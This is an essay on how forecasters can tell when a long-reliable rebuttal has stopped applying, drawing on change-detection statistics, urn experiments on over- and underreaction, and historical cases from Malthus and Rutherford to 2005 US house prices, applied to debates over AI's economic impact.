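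Byrnes thought Tyler Cowen had completely misunderstood what people worried about AI were talking about. He criticised Daron Acemoglu for assuming, without discussion, that the next ten years would bring no techniques far beyond today's language models. Both economists have since signed the statement, Cowen according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) and Acemoglu according to Fortune (2026). Their signatures do not mean that they have changed their forecasts, since the statement says only that AI "may" become radically more powerful, and Acemoglu said he signed because AI needs to be redirected to benefit workers.

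Shulman predicted in 2024 that the allergy would fade as real systems came closer to the hypothetical ones. So far this looks right, though the allergy has not gone completely. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) recounts telling a reporter that, if he still ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, he would regretfully choose today's AI systems over 20 staff economists. The reaction was generally negative, including from many friends and former colleagues, and Furman worries that "unrealistic denials" will keep people from facing the problem. Some of those colleagues may have had good objections.

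The remaining criticism was that economics already has a concept for what Byrnes describes. A commenter suggested treating AGI as something like human capital, the skills and knowledge that make people productive, instead of as equipment. This would resolve much of the complaint about words, but not all of it, because a human skill takes years to acquire and stays with the person who learned it, whereas a company that had trained one AGI could run as many copies as its chips allowed. Byrnes answered that he was criticising economists' snap reactions and not their formal models. That distinction holds up well, since Shulman points out that most economic models of growth predict an explosion if AI can do all the work, even though most economists don't expect one.

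### A journalist who changed his mind

Dylan Matthews dismissed AI risk in 2015 and has since explained which rules of thumb led him to do so. As a journalist at Vox, he went to a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and was surprised that they talked mostly about AI. He worried in an article that a technology that did not exist was distracting them from the world's poorest people. Wiblin (2015), in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves*, quotes the article's claim that "the computer science majors have convinced each other" that computer science research was the best way to save the world, and replies that the early converts were more often mathematicians, philosophers or interdisciplinary researchers.

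By 2026, Matthews thought it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong, as he explained in *The AI people have been right a lot*. He had assumed that if AI mattered so much, mainstream institutions would already be reacting, with computer scientists issuing joint warnings and banks and insurers preparing for a shock. These institutions turned out to be worse at prediction than he had thought, or less interested in it. Even most computer scientists did not foresee how well deep learning, the method behind current AI, would work. He had also distrusted anything that reeked of "futurism". He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but an AI that could outsmart a person required too many leaps of imagination.

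These rules could have failed even if conditions had not changed. If large institutions were never good at looking far ahead, their silence was already weak evidence in 2015. Matthews was probably applying a rule where it had never fitted, as the guard did in his second job at the jeweller's. That is a different mistake from the one Shulman and Byrnes describe.

AI's progress does not refute everything in the old article either. According to Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), Matthews also criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom's calculation that the future could hold 10⁵⁴ years of human life. With a number that large, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction seems to outweigh everything else. Whether people should act on such calculations is as open a question as it was in 2015.

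Matthews now puts much more trust in the people who predicted transformative AI early, though he admits that this too is a blunt heuristic. He notes that two of them, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, made very accurate predictions about AI in 2025, apart from underestimating how much money AI companies would earn. But a good record on AI's capabilities is weaker evidence for their claims about economic growth or extinction. Matthews would once have dismissed a prediction of 30 per cent annual growth outright, and now meets it with "extreme skepticism". He says such predictions "could very well be wrong", but he will listen to anyone who makes a case for them.

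### What follows when a premise fails

A rebuttal gives people a reason to think an alarm is false. If its premise fails, they lose that reason but do not gain one to think the alarm is true. A guard who learns there is jewellery in the back room should stop assuming that every noise is the wind, although the next noise may still be the wind.

Suppose a forecaster looks at the history of automation and puts the chance of lasting mass unemployment by 2050 at 1 per cent. She then accepts that this history tells her nothing about full automation. If she thinks full automation has a 20 per cent chance of arriving by then, and an even chance of causing mass unemployment if it does, her new estimate is

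0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.108,

or about 11 per cent. Her estimate has risen elevenfold, and she still thinks mass unemployment probably won't happen. The size of the increase depends on the 20 per cent and the even chance, and she cannot get either number from the failure of the old rebuttal. She needs evidence about AI for one, and evidence about economies and governments for the other.

Economists who accept the hypothetical still reach very different answers depending on their assumptions. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) ran one model with several assumptions about AI's progress up to 2030. In their modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, GDP grows by 15 per cent a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

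Byrnes's argument about force needs even more support. An economist can agree that AGI would be nothing like an injection-moulding machine and still doubt that anyone will build it soon or that it would turn against people.

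## How hard it is to tell that conditions have changed

Someone who trusts old rebuttals can accept that conditions sometimes change and still use a rebuttal until it starts to fail. Critics answer that by then it may be too late. Who is right depends on how quickly people can recognise a change from a few failures, without abandoning a good rebuttal at every surprise. Statisticians have worked out the best anyone could do at this, and psychologists have tested how far people fall short of it.

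### Laplace's rule assumes fixed odds

The rule of succession, under which Russell's chicken should have been most confident of being fed on the day it was killed, comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He assumed no prior knowledge, so he treated every chance of success between 0 and 1 as equally likely. He then weighted each possible chance by how well it would have predicted the record so far, and took the average. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902), Laplace took history to be 5,000 years long and used the rule to put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to one.

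Laplace knew that the rule had limits. He thought the odds were far better still for anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons, which is close to Norton's point that the mechanism justifies the inference. He also wrote that in a game of heads or tails where the players change the coin at every throw, "the past can shed no light upon the future".

Most rebuttals fall somewhere between the sunrise and the changing coin. For a record with some failures, Laplace's rule estimates the chance of success in the next case as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of successes in n cases. Suppose a rebuttal has been right in 990 of 1,000 cases, and then conditions change so that it is right only half the time. The estimate would take about 960 more cases to fall even to 75 per cent, because the rule gives the oldest case as much weight as the newest.

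### Bayes's rule with a chance of change

A better method allows for change from the start. It needs a transition probability, which is the chance that the regime changes between one observation and the next. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give the standard formula. Let p be the probability that the regime had already changed by the last case, and q the transition probability. Before the next case, the probability of change has crept up to

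p′ = p + (1 − p)q.

Once the result of that case is in, Bayes's rule gives

new p = p′L / (p′L + 1 − p′),

where L is the number of times more probable the result is under the new regime than under the old. L measures the result's diagnosticity, or how strongly it favours one regime over the other.

Take a rebuttal that is right 99 per cent of the time in the old regime and 50 per cent in the new, with a 1 per cent chance of change per case. Suppose everyone knows that the old regime held until now, so that p′ is 0.01. Then the rebuttal fails. A failure has a probability of 1 per cent under the old regime and 50 per cent under the new, so L is 50, and

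new p = (0.01 × 50) / (0.01 × 50 + 0.99) ≈ 0.34.

One failure raises the probability that conditions have changed from 1 per cent to about 34 per cent, and a second in a row raises it to about 96 per cent. The rebuttal then has only about a 52 per cent chance of being right next time. Laplace's rule, applied to the record of 990 successes in 1,000 cases followed by the same two failures, would still put that chance at 98.7 per cent.

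A success is much weaker evidence than a failure. If the rebuttal works again after its first failure, the probability that conditions have changed falls only from 34 to 21 per cent, because even a rebuttal that is now right only half the time will often succeed. It takes nearly six successes to cancel one failure. For the same reason, a lucky run of successes may hide a change that has already happened. If people have seen only a long run of successes before the first failure, and can't be sure that the old conditions lasted until then, that failure raises the probability of change to about 51 per cent instead of 34.

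The answer also depends heavily on the transition probability.

| Chance of change per case | Probability of change after one failure | After two in a row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 5% | 72% |
| 1% | 34% | 96% |
| 10% | 85% | 99.7% |

Two people can therefore see the same failure, reason about it without error, and put the probability that conditions have changed at 5 per cent and 85 per cent. They disagree because they started with different views about how often conditions change, and one failure cannot settle that. A second failure brings their estimates much closer together, but it may not come for a long time. If verdicts on a class of claims arrive once a decade, even the middle row implies only one change in a thousand years on average. Someone who expects a change about once a century should use the bottom row.

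### False alarms and missed alarms

People also have to decide how probable a change must be before they act. In the 1960s the mathematician Albert Shiryaev proved that, if the chance of change is the same at every step, the best policy is to raise the alarm as soon as the probability that a change has happened passes a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the chance of a false alarm is at most 10 per cent. A lower threshold means detecting real changes sooner but raising more false alarms.

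Two crude policies for the same rebuttal show the trade-off. The first is to drop the rebuttal after a single failure. This gives a false alarm once in 100 cases on average under the old conditions, and takes an average of two cases to detect a real change. The second is to wait for two failures in a row, which gives a false alarm only once in about 10,100 cases but takes an average of six cases to detect a change. If a verdict arrives every week, a hundredfold cut in false alarms is worth waiting four more weeks. If verdicts arrive once a decade, detecting a change takes an average of 20 years under the first policy and 60 under the second.

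At that pace, the nervous policy would produce a false alarm for any one rebuttal only once in a thousand years, which may make it look obviously better. But experts have many rebuttals, and someone who applied the policy to a hundred of them would wrongly announce a new era about once a decade.

No cleverer method avoids the trade-off. Halme and Koivunen give a lower limit on the average delay, which holds when false alarms are rare:

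delay ≥ log(γ) / I,

where γ is the average number of cases between false alarms and I is the average amount of information in each case after the change (the average logarithm of L). In the example, I is about 1.6, so making false alarms ten times rarer costs at least one and a half extra cases. If the rebuttal's accuracy had fallen only to 90 per cent, I would be about 0.14 and the same improvement would cost about 16 cases, or 160 years at one verdict a decade.

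A modest change can be hard to detect. In *Quickest Change Detection*, Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) generated random numbers and, after the 500th, raised the average by a tenth of a standard deviation. The change isn't visible in a plot of the data, and Shiryaev's method needed about 500 more numbers to detect it. A modest change in accuracy can still do serious harm, as it would in the pillow shop.

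Another standard method is the cumulative sum. The forecaster keeps a running score, adding to it after each failure and subtracting a little after each success, and raises the alarm when the score passes a threshold. Because the score never goes below zero, ten thousand successes leave it no lower than ten do, so a long record of success does not delay the alarm once the rebuttal starts failing. This method gives the shortest possible worst-case delay. A long record still helps the forecaster estimate how often the rebuttal fails in normal times.

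The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Halme and Koivunen describe a version of the cumulative sum for harms that compound with delay, such as a failure spreading through a power grid. It adds a fixed amount to the score after every case, so the alarm comes sooner. People who think AI could escape human control will want something like this. But Ehrlich's campaign to end food aid is a reminder that false alarms can also kill people, and no formula can determine how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid missing one real change.

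Sometimes waiting for evidence is pointless. Veeravalli and Banerjee point out that if each observation carries much less information than the forecaster's prior knowledge of when change was likely, the best policy comes close to setting a date in advance and ignoring the observations. The chicken was in this position. If it knew when the man usually killed his chickens, it should have planned to leave before then, however well he was feeding it.

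### Red and blue urns

Companies have made both mistakes. In the late 1980s Xerox saw Japanese chipmakers moving to a manufacturing method that used X-rays, concluded that the whole industry was about to change, and shifted significant resources into the method, but the change did not come. A decade earlier the managers of Schwinn, then the dominant American bicycle maker, had dismissed the mountain bike as a fad, which contributed to the company's eventual bankruptcy. Massey and Wu (2005) describe both cases in *Detecting Regime Shifts* but warn against reading much into them, since the right answer is easy to see afterwards. They instead ran experiments in which the right answer could be calculated.

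In the first, 40 people at the University of Chicago watched a computer draw balls from an urn. The computer started with a mostly red urn, and before each draw it might switch permanently to a mostly blue one. After each of ten draws, the subjects stated the probability that the switch had happened. The percentages of red balls in the two urns were 60 and 40 (hard to tell apart), 75 and 25 (fairly distinct) or 90 and 10 (very distinct), and the chance of a switch before each draw was 2, 5, 10 or 20 per cent, which made 12 settings. The computer displayed the urns' percentages and the chance of a switch throughout, and the subjects earned more for accurate answers.

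Massey and Wu expected people to pay most attention to the balls and too little to the system producing them, which they call system neglect. The system here means the chance of a switch and the difference between the urns. *Learning to Detect Change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013) gives an example in which the first two balls are blue. If the urns are hard to tell apart and the chance of a switch is 5 per cent, the correct probability that a switch has happened is about 17 per cent. If the urns are very distinct and the chance is 20 per cent, it is over 90 per cent. Someone who answers 60 per cent both times has overreacted in the first case and underreacted in the second.

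The results broadly followed this pattern. In the setting with the clearest signals and most frequent switches, a blue ball should typically have raised people's estimates by 23 percentage points but raised them by only 12. In the noisiest and most stable setting, it should have raised them by about 6 points but raised them by 2. The shortfall was larger in the first setting in points but not as a proportion, so these averages alone only weakly support the pattern. A model fitted to all the answers gave stronger support. By its estimates, people treated a 2 per cent chance of a switch as if it were about 3.4 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance as if it were about 10 per cent.

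The second study dealt with a possible flaw. When the correct answer is close to 100 per cent, careless mistakes can only be too low, so they look like underreaction. Massey and Wu therefore chose sequences of six balls for which the correct final answer was near 40, 50 or 60 per cent in every setting. The same pattern appeared, and 29 of the 32 subjects mostly followed it.

In the third study, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball, earning 9 cents for each correct guess. They were right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for perfect reasoning, and changed their predictions 42 per cent more often than they should have. Ideally, they would have started predicting blue when a switch became more likely than not. In the noisiest and most stable setting, they first predicted blue when the probability of a switch was on average only 11 per cent. In the clearest and most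 changeable setting, they waited until it was 90 per cent.

Overall, people reacted too little in the first study and too much in the third, although the urns were almost the same. Massey and Wu predict only that people will lean further towards overreaction when change is rare and signals are noisy than when change is common and signals are clear. They do not claim that people in general are too slow or too quick to see change, so neither side of the AI debate can cite these experiments as proof that the other is biased. Sceptics who accuse enthusiasts of overreacting first have to show that change is rare and the signals are noisy, while enthusiasts who accuse sceptics of complacency have to show the opposite.

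### Practice, replication and rival explanations

Experience may not make experts much better at this task than students who are new to it. Li and colleagues gave 240 people 20 rounds each in a single setting and told them after every round when the switch had happened. Their earnings rose from 84 per cent of what perfect reasoning would have earned in the first four rounds to 87 per cent in the last four. Few experts on technology or the economy ever get that much practice with such clear feedback. Most of the improvement came where signals were clear. People learned least where a red ball often came straight after a blue one, making each apparent sign of change seem like a false alarm. This finding is tentative because there were only 12 settings to compare.

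Wang, Wu and Wu (2026), in *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, repeated the urn task with 30 people in a brain scanner and included a chance of change as low as 1 per cent. Their subjects treated a 1 per cent chance as 3.7 per cent and a 10 per cent chance as 6.5 per cent, so they responded to a tenfold difference as if it were less than twofold.

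The pattern is well established, but its cause is less certain. In comments that the journal eLife printed with the paper, one reviewer listed other explanations. People are known to be bad with probabilities stated as numbers, and some subjects may have ignored the numbers or moved their answers towards 50 per cent. Or they may have pulled each number towards the average of those they had seen in the experiment, which would also make 1 per cent seem higher and 10 per cent seem lower. Wang and colleagues replied that Massey and Wu had addressed most of these problems by matching the correct answers across settings and by asking for predictions as well as probabilities.

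That is a good reply to the point about shading answers, but a weaker one to the point about averages, because Massey and Wu's subjects also saw many settings. The experiment by Li and colleagues is better evidence on averages, because each subject saw only one setting and had no others to average it with, yet the pattern still appeared in a milder form. These subjects may still have brought a rough idea from everyday life of how likely change normally is. For the AI debate, the exact cause matters less than the finding that people adjust too little for how changeable their surroundings are.

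A similar pattern appears where the stakes are higher and no regime changes. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested 500 people on 16 strengths of evidence and found that they treated very weak signals as about twice as strong as they were, and strong ones as weaker than they were. When subjects could buy signals, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. Augenblick and colleagues also examined more than 5 million sports bets and 4 million daily prices of options on the American stock market. In both markets, prices moved too much on news that arrived long before the outcome and tended to move too little close to it.

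### Which setting the AI debate resembles

People disagree about both of the numbers that the experimenters displayed on the screen. Their estimate of the chance of change depends on what they count. It will be low if they count transformations as large as the Industrial Revolution, which are very rare in history, and much higher if they count the times critics have had to withdraw a statement about what AI cannot do. Both are real events, but they are different kinds of change, and a high rate of withdrawn statements does not establish a high rate of large transformations.

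How clear the signals are depends on the question. When an AI system proves a famous theorem, that is strong evidence about what AI can do but much weaker evidence about employment. Narayanan and Kapoor's slow-diffusion argument relies on this gap between AI's abilities and their effect on jobs, while the AI Futures Project expects the gap to close and so gives the same news more weight. The same person could easily underreact to the theorem as evidence about AI's abilities and overreact to it as evidence about next year's jobs.

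The results from betting and options markets give some support to people who think AI news moves opinion too much, at least for outcomes that are decades away. Someone who expects AGI within two or three years can reply that people are now more likely to be reacting too little, but that reply assumes AGI is close, which is the point in dispute.

The urns also leave out several difficulties. The switch between them is sudden and equally likely at every draw, whereas the share of work that machines can do may rise gradually. It is also easier to agree on the color of a ball than on whether a rebuttal has failed. Claims about house prices and inflation can at least be checked against regular official figures, but it may take decades for both sides to agree on whether a claim that AI will end most employment was right.

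Massey and Wu note that in most real situations people don't know how stable their surroundings are or how informative the signals are, and they recommend putting more effort into finding out. Because verdicts are so rare, the most useful evidence about AI will often come from checking a rebuttal's premise directly, for example by measuring each year how many tasks machines still cannot do.

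## Two early cases: Malthus on population and Rutherford on atomic energy

In the 1790s, new scientific discoveries, the spread of printing and above all the French Revolution had convinced many able people that society was about to become far better. The English philosopher William Godwin and the French mathematician Condorcet argued that people and their institutions could keep improving without any known limit. Thomas Malthus, a young clergyman, replied in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) that population growth would always prevent such improvement.

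Malthus enjoyed reading the optimists and disliked how their opponents condemned all such speculation "in the gross". He promised to retract his view if anyone could remove the difficulty, but he put the burden of proof on the optimists. He wrote that a writer who thinks people will eventually turn into ostriches ought first to show that their necks are getting longer.

Malthus starts with a country that grows enough food for seven million people to live comfortably. They marry young and raise more children, so the population reaches seven and a half or eight million before the harvest has grown. More labourers now compete for the same work, and more buyers for the same food, so wages fall and prices rise. Poor people put off marrying and struggle to raise families, and the population stops growing. Cheap labour then encourages farmers to plough new land until food is plentiful again, and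 the cycle repeats.

Malthus thought food production would always fall behind population because population multiplies while harvests grow only by a fixed amount. Americans, who had plenty of land, had doubled in number in 25 years. For Britain, he assumed that the annual harvest could grow by its current size every 25 years, which he considered "certainly far beyond the truth".

| Years from the start | Population if nothing checks it | People the food can support |
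| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7 million | 7 million |
| 25 | 14 million | 14 million |
| 50 | 28 million | 21 million |
| 75 | 56 million | 28 million |
| 100 | 112 million | 35 million |

Malthus rested his argument on two "fixed laws of our nature", that people need food and that sexual desire will stay much as it is. Because nobody had ever seen these laws change, he wrote, "we have no right to conclude that they will ever cease" to hold. He was right about both laws, although the same reasoning would mislead Russell's chicken, which expects to be fed on the day it is killed because it has been fed every day before. His argument failed because it also assumed that food production would grow slowly and that people who could afford to raise more children would keep having them, and both assumptions could stop being true.

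### How well Malthus described the past

Malthus was largely right about most of the history before him. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries with better and worse technology and land. If Malthus was right, better technology and land should have produced more people but not richer ones. They used how early each society had taken up farming as a rough measure of its technology. According to Collins's summary of the results in *Using the Malthusian model to measure technology*, better technology raised population density between the years 1 and 1500 but had no effect on income per person.

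Incomes could therefore stay flat despite a great deal of technological progress, because population growth absorbed the gains. Someone who looked only at living standards would have concluded that there was no progress.

The English record fits less neatly. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimated productivity from 1250 to 1870, allowing for the rise in wages when plagues cut the population. They found no productivity growth before 1600. They also found that population growth pulled wages down, as Malthus argued, but only weakly. The effect was weaker than his account implies, and wages could stay away from their supposed natural level for long periods even before the Industrial Revolution.

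### What ended the Malthusian regime

Faster productivity growth was part of the answer. Bouscasse and colleagues put it at 2 per cent a decade between 1600 and 1800 and 5 per cent a decade between 1810 and 1860. They attribute much of the faster growth in output during the Industrial Revolution to a different cause, which is that land became less important. A cotton mill needs much less land per worker than a farm does, so extra workers do less to reduce wages. In a simple model,

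wage ∝ A / L^α,

where A is productivity, L is the number of workers and α is land's share in production. If α is one half, doubling the workforce cuts wages by 29 per cent unless productivity rises by 41 per cent, which takes about 175 years at 2 per cent a decade. If α is one fifth, productivity has to rise by only 15 per cent, and at 5 per cent a decade that takes about 28 years. These values of α are only illustrative, but with the second set of numbers the economy almost keeps up with the American rate of population growth that Malthus used in his table.

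Birth rates also fell. They were already falling in France when Malthus wrote, and in England they began a lasting fall in the 1870s. Richer families started having fewer children, so higher incomes no longer set off the population growth that had once cancelled them out. Condorcet had suggested that people would come to limit their families deliberately, but Malthus had rejected the idea as immoral. Sexual desire came to lead less reliably to births, so birth rates could fall without the fading of desire that Godwin had speculated about.

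Scholars still dispute when Malthusian stagnation gave way to modern growth. Galor (2005), in *Unified Growth Theory*, treats the two as "distinct regimes" with a transition between them, but the transition looks different depending on what people measure. If Bouscasse and colleagues are right, productivity started growing almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which counts against the theory that England's political reforms started growth. However, their growth estimates have changed substantially between versions. The 2021 abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), gave 4 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1810, twice the later estimate. Another version of *When Did Growth Begin?* gave 3 per cent until 1760 and 6 per cent from 1770.

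Malthus can hardly be blamed for missing the growth in productivity, since economists with six centuries of data cannot settle its rate to within a factor of two. Real wages also stagnated in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, which Bouscasse and colleagues explain by rapid population growth. A labourer's wages in 1798 would therefore have seemed to confirm Malthus's essay, although productivity had been rising slowly for two hundred years.

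Malthus softened his position in the 1803 edition of *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, accepting that people could hold their numbers down by marrying late without falling into vice. The text remained substantially the same after that, according to an edition that prints parts of the two versions together.

Malthus's argument was still in use long after his death. In 1966 Austin Robinson, secretary of the Royal Economic Society, introduced a reprint of Malthus by calling it still "a tract for the times". By then England's birth rate had been falling, with interruptions, for about 90 years. But Robinson was thinking of economic development, and populations in many poor countries were growing very fast, so he had better reasons than the English record alone would suggest. Malthus had written to rebut utopian hopes, but by this time his argument had become a warning about population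 growth, which Ehrlich took up two years later.

### Rutherford and "moonshine"

The hope that Ernest Rutherford rebutted was newer. Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, ran the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge. In 1921 a speaker told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that atomic energy could provide "an illimitable supply of power" (Evening Post, *Illimitable Power*, 1921). In 1932 two of Rutherford's colleagues, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, split lithium nuclei with a beam of protons (positively charged particles). One British newspaper, quoted in New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest*, said this might multiply the available electrical power 160 times.

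Rutherford answered such claims at the association's meeting in September 1933. According to a passage from The Times, reproduced by the physics blog Backreaction in *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he accepted that a single reaction might release far more energy than the proton had supplied, but said the method would lose energy on average. He called any hope of getting useful power by transforming atoms "moonshine".

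This was correct for proton beams. Cockcroft and Walton could give a proton up to about 0.7 million electronvolts of energy. When a proton enters a lithium nucleus, the nucleus splits and releases about 17 million electronvolts, roughly 25 times as much. The experimenters would have recovered the energy they gave the protons if one proton in 25 had caused a reaction. Far fewer than one in a million did, because the nucleus is tiny and its positive charge repels protons, which mostly lose their energy to the surrounding electrons. Backreaction compares producing power this way to running an engine on antimatter made at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

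Rutherford's calculation had shown that firing charged particles at nuclei was a hopeless source of power, but his last remark covered every way of transforming atoms, including methods that nobody had tried. Newspapers then dropped the few qualifications he had made. Under the heading "A theory exploded", the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) told New Zealand readers that experiments had proved hopes of atomic power to be moonshine.

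Rutherford had once faced this kind of certainty himself. Nature's report of the 1933 meeting, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), recalls that in 1907 the eminent physicist Lord Kelvin did not accept that radioactive elements turn into other elements. A colleague wrote to The Times that Kelvin would change his mind if he read the evidence. Kelvin replied that he had read Rutherford's book and remained unconvinced.

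### The neutron and the chain reaction

James Chadwick, who also worked at the Cavendish, had announced the discovery of the neutron in February 1932, a year and a half before the speech. A neutron has no charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. The Nature report that called hopes of atomic power "the merest moonshine" also predicted that the neutron would prove "a very powerful weapon of research".

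Proving Rutherford wrong required both the neutron and a reaction that supplied its own neutrons. Without such a reaction, physicists had to make neutrons by firing charged particles at elements such as beryllium, and most of those particles missed, so each neutron still took a great deal of energy to produce.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Nazi Germany, said he read the report in The Times in London that same month. The report briefly mentioned neutrons, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*. Szilard said that while crossing a street, he realized that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could cause two more.

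Let k be the average number of further reactions that each reaction causes. When k is below 1, one neutron from outside produces 1/(1 − k) reactions in total, which is two if k is 0.5 and a hundred if k is 0.99. Once k reaches 1, the reaction can keep itself going, and above 1 it grows. If k is 2, then after 80 steps one neutron has turned into about 10²⁴, enough to split every atom in roughly half a kilogram of uranium. Rutherford's calculation assumed that experimenters had to supply energy for every reaction separately, but they only need to supply it to start a chain reaction.

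Szilard began filing for a patent in 1934, but he did not know of any element that would work. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who examined the patent on his blog Nuclear Secrecy, calls its details "kind of a confused mess". Szilard's main example passed neutrons back and forth between carbon and beryllium and relied on a double neutron that nobody had observed. Another proposed reaction would have absorbed energy. Szilard named uranium and thorium as candidates in an early claim, but later removed the claim. Wellerstein concludes that before 1938 a reasonable person could have dismissed the scheme as too speculative.

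One reader objected that double neutrons were not a crank's idea, since Rutherford had proposed them in 1920. Wellerstein answered that speculating about a particle is different from patenting a machine that needs it. That seems right, but it concerns whether Szilard's design would work. Szilard's criticism of Rutherford required only that some reaction that multiplies neutrons might be possible, and nobody had ruled that out.

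Few people could have learned of Szilard's idea anyway, because he feared what it might lead to and had the patent kept secret until 1949. Expert opinion remained mixed. Science News repeated the old rebuttal in a 1936 headline, *Vast Power from Atoms Hopeless for Industrial Uses*, but a year later it published *May Yet Tap Atom’s Energy, Yale Scientist Declares*. The Italian physicist Enrico Fermi had already bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and split it without realising. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone followed this up.

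In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the nucleus had split. Szilard recognised at once that fission might be the reaction he had been looking for. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an account on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book warning that AI could wipe out humanity, says Fermi's first response to the idea of a chain reaction was "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi pressed him, Fermi said he meant a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent, but Rabi did not think that was remote for something that might kill them.

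Within months, experiments showed that fission does release spare neutrons. On 2 December 1942 Fermi's own team in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor. The rebuttal had lasted about seven years after the discovery of the neutron, but the physicists closest to the work abandoned it almost as soon as fission was discovered.

### What Rutherford may have meant

The historian of science John Jenkin doubts that Rutherford believed his own rebuttal. In *Atomic Energy is "Moonshine"* (2011), which Backreaction quotes, Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew nuclear energy might be released, especially with neutrons, and that his later dismissals were "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a terrible new weapon.

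Rutherford had a motive for playing down atomic energy. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that he feared people might release it before they had learned to live in peace. But he could have feared atomic weapons while thinking them very unlikely, and he needed no secret reason to make his remarks about proton beams, because they were true. The newspaper report *The Power of the Atom* shows that he was already doubtful in the 1920s, before anyone had found the neutron. Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr also doubted that atomic power was coming soon, so Jenkin's theory could at most explain Rutherford's statements, not theirs. If the theory is correct, though, the public had even less reason to rely on the moonshine remark, because an expert trying to prevent panic or a weapons race may sound exactly like one who has checked the physics.

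### A slow change and a published clue

Malthus's contemporaries would have had great trouble detecting the change while it was happening. Productivity was rising too slowly for anyone to notice in a lifetime, and population growth hid the effect on wages. Births were a better indicator, but Britain did not hold its first census until 1801, and even a careful observer of France could not have known whether other countries would follow.

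In Rutherford's case, the first clue was the neutron. Its discovery was already in print, and he mentioned it in the same speech, but physicists had no reason to connect it with the calculation about power. The neutron was still weak evidence that atomic energy was coming, because a chain reaction also needed an element that nobody had identified. A sensible physicist in 1933 could have withdrawn the claim that atomic power was moonshine and still thought it unlikely.

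Waiting for the rebuttal to fail would have worked especially badly here, because every attempt to get useful power from the nucleus failed until k reached 1 in Chicago. Szilard was ready for fission because he had asked which assumption Rutherford's calculation depended on and had spent five years looking for an element that would make it false.

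## Two recent cases: American house prices and inflation

The economists who dismissed warnings about American house prices in 2005 and about inflation in 2021 had much better data than Malthus or Rutherford, with new official figures every month or quarter. They missed both changes anyway, though people still dispute how wrong they were about inflation.

### House prices had "never" fallen nationwide

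Average American house prices rose by 13.4 per cent in the year to mid-2005, according to *Largest U.S. House Price Increases in More Than 25 Years* (2005), a press release from the federal housing regulator OFHEO. Several economists were already warning of a crash. In July 2005 a television interviewer asked Ben Bernanke, then President George W. Bush's chief economic adviser, what the worst case would be if prices fell across the country. Bernanke rejected the premise. "We've never had a decline in house prices on a nationwide basis," he said, according to a transcript in *Federal Reserve Board Chairman Ben Bernanke's Greatest Hits*, a collection by the Washington think tank CEPR. He thought prices would more likely slow down or level off.

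Since the Second World War, house prices had fallen in some regions but not nationwide. Mother Jones describes a meeting from Bernanke's time on the board of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, where an economist predicted that California would suffer most. Bernanke answered that people had been saying so since he bought his first house in 1979. The magazine's writer, who lost $40,000 on a house he bought in California in 1989, pointed out that those people had been right in 1990.

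In *Reasonable People Did Disagree*, Gerardi, Foote and Willen reviewed what economists wrote about housing during the boom. One of the optimists, John Quigley, argued in 2003 that a large national fall was unlikely because American housing markets are local and move only loosely together, and because house prices rarely fall much in cash terms. His argument depended on the premise that nothing would push most local markets down at once.

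The claim of "never" also covered a shorter period than it seemed to. House prices did fall nationally in the early 1930s, but a chart that Federal Reserve staff showed policymakers in June 2005 began in 1976 (*Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee*, 2005). Reinhart and Rogoff's warning about short records applies here. After 60 years without a national fall, Laplace's rule of succession gives about a 5 per cent chance (3 in 64) that one will begin in the next three years, compared with about 9 per cent after 30 years.

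### Which lending conditions changed

In the minutes of its June 2005 meeting, the Federal Reserve (2005) noted a "modest shift toward potentially riskier types of mortgages", including loans on which borrowers at first paid only the interest. Bernanke later said that 30 to 40 per cent of new mortgages in 2005 were non-traditional, according to Fox News' *Bernanke Pretty Clear Housing Market Cooling but Should Land Softly*.

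The minutes listed several reasons not to worry. Lenders had plenty of capital and had passed much of the risk to other investors, the risky loans had performed well so far, and mortgage debt had fallen relative to the value of the houses. The last two reasons depended on the boom. As long as prices rose, a borrower in difficulty could sell at a profit or take out a new loan, and debt had fallen relative to house values only because those values had soared.

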